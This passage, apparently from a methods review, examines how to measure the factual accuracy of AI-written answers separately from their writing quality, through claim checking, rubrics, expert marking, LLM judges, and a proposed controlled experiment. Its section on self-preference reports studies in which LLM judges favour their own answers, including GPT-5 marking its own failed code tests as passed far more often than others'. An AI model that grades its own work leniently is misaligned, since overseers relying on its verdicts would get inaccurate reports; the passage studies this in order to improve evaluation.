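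People can also prefer advice that helps them less. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compares several styles of AI advice for people evaluating information. The participants' favourite style, which they called "concise and easy to use", did not significantly improve their accuracy. Among the styles meant to encourage reflection, the one that helped most came third in their preferences.

### When preference is a fair guide to accuracy

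A judge's preference is a fair guide to accuracy if the judge knows the subject, has the sources and enough time to use them, and is comparing answers whose errors matter to the question. None of these conditions is enough by itself.

A judge's expertise needs outside evidence, such as a degree or a test. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who rated their knowledge of a subject highly were no better than others at telling when a model was right about it, though few of them may have been experts. Sources help only if the judge opens them, and the study of citations and trust suggests that most readers won't unless the task requires it.

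Taking more time doesn't guarantee careful checking. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the correlation between the time people took and the accuracy of their judgements was only 0.10. People may have taken longer over harder cases, which would hide some of the benefit of time. They were also too confident when they were wrong, so asking judges how sure they are won't reliably identify the wrong judgements.

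Better writing can easily outweigh a small error. Suppose the false answer in the drone example gave the right reason for leaving out the photographs but misstated the make of the camera, and so got 8 for accuracy instead of 4. The correct answer would then win only if *vr* were above 3/4. With *v* at 0.8, the judge would need an *r* of at least 0.94, which is higher than the expert's in the table. Choosing the better-written answer would be reasonable, but the choice would not show which answer was more accurate.

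The SciDQA comparison meets some of these conditions, since the judge knew machine learning and had the reference answer. But Singh and colleagues don't report whether the judge went back to the paper or how long each verdict took.

The OpenScholar judges had the expertise to check the answers but not enough time. The contract-law professors were better able to spot errors, because they could recognise many wrong statements of the law without looking anything up.

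## Scoring accuracy separately from writing

To find out which writer got more facts right, researchers have to score accuracy by itself. They can check an answer claim by claim, compare it with a list of required points, have experts mark its errors, or have judges rate each quality separately.

### Checking one claim at a time

Claim checking needs an answer and a set of trusted sources. A language model splits the answer into short statements, and a person or another model looks for support for each one in the sources. The usual result is the answer's factual precision:

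$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{claims the sources support}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

A correct paraphrase gets full credit, with no extra credit for good writing, but the score depends heavily on what counts as one claim. The false answer about the drone photographs was "The team left them out because rain had streaked the lens. The error rate then fell from 9% to 6%."

| Claims in the answer | Supported | Factual precision |
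|---|---|---|
| One per sentence | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Photographs left out; rain on the lens; 9% before; 6% after | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| The same four, plus two true claims about the drone's weight and the pilots' licences | 5 of 6 | 83% |

The only error is the same in every row. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) gives experimental evidence that the splitting method changes scores of this kind. Splitting can also change the meaning. If it had rained on some other flight, "the team left them out" and "rain had streaked the lens" would both be true, but the split would have removed the false "because". *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that the pieces can be factual but misrepresent the original claim. This problem is especially serious for questions that ask for a reason.

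Obvious claims inflate the score too. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text easily exceed 80%. Their remedy is a filter between splitting and checking. It drops any claim that follows from another, and gives each remaining claim *c* the weight

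$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid \text{obvious statements about the topic})$$

A claim that is certain given the obvious statements has a weight of 0, while one with a probability of 1% has a weight of 4.6. The filter keeps the set of claims with the greatest total weight. It would probably keep the claim about how heavy the drone is, because that is hard to guess, so the filter also needs a relevance check, which Jiang and colleagues offer as an option.

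In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a language model labels each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and only supported claims count towards the score. The padded drone answer would score 3 out of 6. This stops padding from helping, but a true irrelevant claim lowers the score as much as a false one. To measure accuracy, it is better to report the four counts separately.

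The checker can also accept too many claims. Hwang and colleagues had 15 researchers check 80 claims from AI-written reports against the cited passages. The researchers and an LLM judge agreed 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the LLM accepted a claim that the researcher had not, so it would overestimate the share of supported claims by about 22 percentage points. This would do little harm to a comparison if the error were the same for human and GPT-4 answers, but nobody tested this on human answers.

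Factual precision also ignores omissions. An answer consisting of one true sentence scores 100%.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of points that a good answer to a particular question must contain. An expert writes the list, a person or model checks which points an answer covers, and the score is the share of available marks the answer earns. The score measures completeness directly but accuracy only on the required points, so an answer can cover every point, add false statements and still get full marks unless the rubric also deducts marks for errors.

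Asai and colleagues built rubrics for 100 computer-science questions. For each question, two annotators searched the web, listed the key points, marked them as "must-have" or "nice-to-have" and attached supporting quotations. They could then revise their lists after seeing four AI systems' answers. The final lists averaged 4.4 key points, which determine 60% of the score. The other 40% comes from general criteria such as length, level of expertise and citations, so a good part of the score depends on presentation.

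To see whether the choice of annotator mattered, Asai and colleagues had two people write separate rubrics for ten questions, then used each rubric to score the same four answers per question. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.79 when the general criteria were included and 0.60 when they were left out. The general criteria are the same in both rubrics, so they raise the correlation automatically. The lower figure is a better guide to how far experts agree on what an answer must contain, though ten questions give only a rough estimate.

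Annotators often also asked for background, elaboration and challenges that the question didn't strictly require. Asai and colleagues found that language models were good at supplying background, which gives them an advantage over a writer who answers the question directly. A researcher could reduce this advantage by counting only the must-have points and having a second expert delete any that the question doesn't ask for.

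Rubrics written by a model aren't necessarily worse than human-written ones. Hwang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4 to build rubrics by collecting points from several reports and merging them. Five experts compared these pooled rubrics with human-written ones and with ones a model had written from memory. The pooled rubrics won 70% of their comparisons and the human-written ones won 28% of theirs. But the experts were asked to judge coverage and comprehensiveness, which favours longer lists, and any point missing from all the reports would probably be missing from the rubric too.

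### Having experts mark errors

Experts can also mark faulty passages in the text and sort them by type of error, as the HaluQuestQA judges did. This method needs no list of expected points, and it can catch a false causal link that splitting the answer into separate claims would lose. Other people can then check the marked passages and the experts' explanations. However, an unmarked passage is not necessarily correct, because the expert may have missed an error.

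Experts may also change their minds about what they marked. Hwang and colleagues asked experts to flag irrelevant paragraphs, then showed them 151 places where an LLM judge had disagreed, with the model's reasons where available. The experts kept their own marking in only about 15% to 17% of cases. Otherwise they adopted the model's verdict or called the difference subjective. Some may have found the model's reasons persuasive because they saw no equally fluent reasons for the opposite verdict. Factual errors should be less open to opinion than relevance, but a second expert should still mark the same answers without seeing the first expert's markings.

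### Rating each quality separately

Rating accuracy and writing separately takes less work than marking every error. In *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*, Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025) collected four answers to each of 300 questions from the Reddit forum behind ELI5. Reddit users wrote two of the answers, and ChatGPT generated the other two in May 2023, one in a deliberately casual style. Three crowd workers rated each answer, with ten web pages to help them check facts.

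They rated factuality from 0 to 3, and both the amount of information and the formality from −1 (too little) to 1 (too much). They also rated overall acceptability from 0 to 3. Kamoda and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts acceptability from the other three ratings:

$$\text{acceptability} \approx 3 - 2.048\,f - 0.739\,i - 0.335\,m$$

*f*, *i* and *m* are the distances from the ideal factuality, amount of information and formality, each rescaled from 0 to 1. An answer with the worst factuality rating but no other fault would get about 0.95 out of 3, while a factual answer with far too little information would get 2.26. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ratings on answers not used to fit it.

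The crowd workers gave both the factuality and overall ratings, so the large weight is for accuracy as they perceived it, whereas Jahan and colleagues found a tiny weight for accuracy measured by automatic fact checks. The large weight may also be inflated, because someone who likes an answer may rate it highly on everything. Having different people rate factuality and acceptability would remove that problem.

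The separate ratings still provide more information than a preference would. Crowd workers chose one of the two ChatGPT answers as the best of the four 83% of the time. They also rated ChatGPT as more factual, by an average of 2.5 to 1.8, but only 54.5% of its standard-style answers earned the top acceptability rating.

### Expert rankings and benchmark scores

Researchers often check an automatic score by comparing it with experts' overall preferences. Hwang and colleagues tested this practice on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for long reports on computer-science questions. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each report four scores, and the benchmark averages them:

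- **Answer recall:** the share of rubric points the report covers.
- **Answer relevance:** the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- **Citation precision:** the share of citations that support their claims.
- **Citation recall:** the share of claims that their citations fully support.

Five experts, four of them with doctorates, ranked 200 sets of three reports from six AI systems, giving 600 pairs of reports. Hwang and colleagues compared the rankings with the benchmark's scores using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals −1 when one ranking reverses the other.

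Tau was 0.40 across whole systems, a moderate match, but only 0.25 on single answers. Without ties, a tau of 0.25 would mean that the score's ordering of two answers matched the expert's 62.5% of the time. Restricting the data to pairs on which the experts agreed raised tau to 0.60 for systems and 0.36 for single answers.

Much of the mismatch came from Elicit, an AI research assistant that the benchmark ranked second of the six systems and the experts ranked fifth. Without Elicit, the system-level tau rose to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues had put all the reports into one format to hide which system wrote them, and they suspect that this spoiled Elicit's intended presentation. If so, the experts marked Elicit down partly because of the reformatting. With only six systems, changing the rank of one can change tau a great deal.

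The experts then rated each quality directly and also ranked the reports. "Near-experts" judged 20 questions close to their own field, and "deep experts" judged 25 questions they had written themselves, on topics they knew intimately. The table shows how often each LLM score agreed with the experts' overall ranking and with their rating of the same quality.

| LLM score | Near-experts, ranking | Near-experts, same quality | Deep experts, ranking | Deep experts, same quality |
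|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

The answer-recall score looks useless when judged by the rankings alone, but reasonable when compared with ratings of recall. Ties affect percentages like these, but tau for answer recall also rose among near-experts, from 0.00 to 0.49, so ties probably don't explain the whole change. Citation precision is the exception and barely improved.

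The experts also weighed the qualities differently. One expert's rankings followed their own ratings of relevance and recall most closely, while another's depended much more on whether citations supported the claims. Averaging their preferences into a single score hides this difference.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges resemble near-experts more than deep experts. Tau between the overall score and the ranking was 0.50 for near-experts and 0.25 for deep experts. When experts reviewed their disagreements over relevance, near-experts were also more willing to adopt the model's view. The conclusion is plausible, since a deep expert knows things that few written sources cover. However, the two groups judged different questions, and another system had replaced Elicit for the deep experts. The gap between 66.7% and 58.7% in the last row could easily be due to chance, with only 60 and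 75 pairs.

### LLM judges instead of surface metrics

An LLM judge can recognise that "reduces mistakes on unseen data" means the same as "lowers the test error", which ROUGE cannot. In the data from Kamoda and colleagues, the correlation with people's acceptability ratings was 0.19 for ROUGE-1 and 0.14 for ROUGE-L, both below the 0.22 for answer length. The correlation for GPT-4's ratings was 0.70. Asking GPT-4 for three separate ratings and combining them with the fitted weights raised it to 0.72, and equal weights did slightly better, so the choice of weights hardly mattered.

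GPT-4's largest average error was on factuality, which it overrated by 0.24 points. Giving it excerpts from the web pages that the crowd workers had used made its factuality ratings worse, perhaps because it relied too much on the limited information in the excerpts. An LLM judge therefore largely solves the paraphrase problem but can still miss false statements.

LLM judges also have biases that ROUGE doesn't. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that these judges favour longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing, and that their verdicts can depend on which answer comes first. The usual remedy for order effects is to ask twice with the answers swapped and accept a winner only if the verdicts agree. Length bias is harder to correct because a longer answer may be more complete.

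Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If polished writing misleads them all on the same answers, the vote is no better than one judge. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows that when judges share preferences for length and style, averaging their scores or taking a majority vote can amplify mistakes. Its method estimates and removes these shared influences, which reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges.

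### When GPT-4 or a relative is both writer and judge

When a GPT-4 judge compares human and GPT-4 answers, it may favour its own style. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that GPT-4 may prefer systems built on GPT-4 even where people see no difference. LLM judges are often related to the models they score. Two of the three LLM judges in SciDQA's preprint were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and Asai and colleagues used a model from the same family to mark GPT-4o's answers against their rubrics.

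A judge that prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because they may be better. Comparing its scores with people's gives a simple test:

$$\text{self-preference} = (J_G - E_G) - (J_H - E_H)$$

*J* is the LLM judge's average score, *E* is the human judges' average, and the subscripts stand for GPT and human answers. General leniency cancels out. The acceptability ratings from Kamoda and colleagues allow this calculation.

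| Answers | Crowd workers | GPT-4 as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, standard style | 2.46 | 2.94 | +0.48 |
| ChatGPT, casual style | 2.36 | 2.91 | +0.55 |
| Reddit, most votes | 1.38 | 2.07 | +0.69 |
| Reddit, chosen at random | 1.16 | 1.67 | +0.51 |

GPT-4 overrated everyone's answers, and the Reddit users' slightly more than ChatGPT's, so the formula gives about −0.1. This doesn't rule out self-preference, because the scale stops at 3 and GPT-4's scores for ChatGPT's answers were already close to that limit.

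Studies from 2026 differ on how large the bias is. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found it even where a program could verify the verdict. On programming problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations marked with rubrics, GPT-5 gave itself an advantage of more than 4 points out of 100 relative to a panel of models. Self-preference was stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they marked rubrics, and weaker on accuracy than on communication. Using a panel of judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

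Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of the preference judge models seem to show for their own answers comes from uncertainty. A model that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer to it. They therefore replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance of winning, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across their experiments, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent bias, though some models still clearly preferred their own answers.

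*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) also found that harmful self-preference persists mainly where the judge answers badly. It reports that reasoning at length before the verdict reduces the bias, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of this after adding their control.

The direction of the bias varies too. Yang and colleagues had 20 models choose between answers of roughly equal quality. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both presentation orders 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43% for answers by others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. Having the judges compare answers on five qualities one at a time reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro determined which answers were equally good, so any preferences they shared affected the measurement.

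Being told who wrote an answer can affect a judge's score as much as the answer's style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose sets of story elements from a fixed list and then rate one another's choices. Without labels, the judges didn't favour their own choices once the researchers had controlled for quality and strictness. Labelling the same choices "your own selection" instead of "another language model" raised scores by about 0.4 on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. The unlabelled result is compatible with evidence that models favour their own ordinary answers, because the story elements had fixed wording and left no writing style to recognise.

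A study of GPT-4's answers should therefore hide who wrote them, use judges from other model families, and check a sample of the judges' verdicts against those of experts. This protection is incomplete because different families share much of their training data, as *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* notes.

### An experiment to separate accuracy from writing

None of these methods shows how much of a model's lead in preference judgements comes from accuracy and how much from writing. An experiment could separate the two by varying either accuracy or writing while holding the other fixed. OpenAI's shutdown date for GPT-4 has passed, so a new study would need a current model or stored GPT-4 answers.

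Experts check every claim in the human answer and the model's answer to each question, then write a corrected version of both. They also take a corrected answer and plant one error of a kind they found in the originals, such as a false reason or a wrong number. An editor rewrites all the versions in one style, keeping the claims and approximate length. The editor could be a person or a model unrelated to the one being tested. Other experts, who don't know each answer's source and haven't seen the claim checks, choose the better answer in each pair.

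The main comparison has four conditions. These invented figures show how often judges might prefer the model's answer to the human one.

| | Each writer's own style | Common style |
|---|---|---|
| Original errors left in | 65% | 50% |
| Errors corrected | 70% | 55% |

Moving both answers into the common style lowers the model's win rate by 15 points in either row, which is the effect of its writing. Correcting both answers raises the win rate by 5 points, so the model's errors had hurt it slightly more than the human writer's errors had hurt the human. In the last cell, both answers are corrected and in the common style, so the model's remaining lead of 5 points over an even split must come from other content, such as completeness.

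In a separate test, judges compare a corrected answer with the same answer containing one planted error, either in the answer's own style or in the common style.

| Contrast | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Own style against common style | The effect of writing on preference |
| Errors left in against errors corrected | The effect of the difference in the writers' own errors |
| Corrected answers in the common style, against an even split | The effect of completeness and other content |
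| Corrected answer against the same answer with a planted error | How much a known error affects the choice |
| The planted-error result in the model's style against the common style | Whether the model's writing hides errors |

If judges choose the corrected version only half the time, their preferences carry no information about errors of that kind. The claim checks would still show which writer made more of those errors.

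With 100 questions and six pairs per question (four for the main comparison and two with planted errors), the experiment needs 600 preference judgements. The times below come from earlier studies where possible.

| Task | Number | Minutes each | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the human answers | 100 | 56 | 93 |
| Check the claims in the original answers | 200 | 15 | 50 |
| Correct the answers and plant errors | 200 | 15 (assumed) | 50 |
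| Check that rewriting kept the claims | 500 | 5 (assumed) | 42 |
| Choose the better answer | 600 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | | | 435 |

The 56 minutes is the average time researchers took to write an answer for Asai and colleagues. Hwang and colleagues report that experts took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports and 90 minutes when they also rated each quality, which implies about 15 extra minutes per report. These experts checked only five to eight claims per report, so fully checking a long answer would take longer. Twenty minutes per choice is within the 15 to 30 that Xu and colleagues' experts reported. At the $31 an hour that Hwang and colleagues paid, 435 hours would cost about $13,500.

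If the judgements are independent, this gives a better than 80% chance of detecting a 15-point effect of style, or of detecting that judges choose the corrected version 60% of the time. Detecting the 5-point effect of the writers' own errors would take about 750 questions, which is the main reason for planting errors.

The common style is the weakest part of the design. As Elicit's case suggests, a format that suits one writer may make another's work worse, so the researchers should try a second common style on some of the questions. They could also give half the judges 5 minutes per pair and the other half 35. The total judging time would stay the same, and the planted errors would show how much the extra time helps judges notice false statements.
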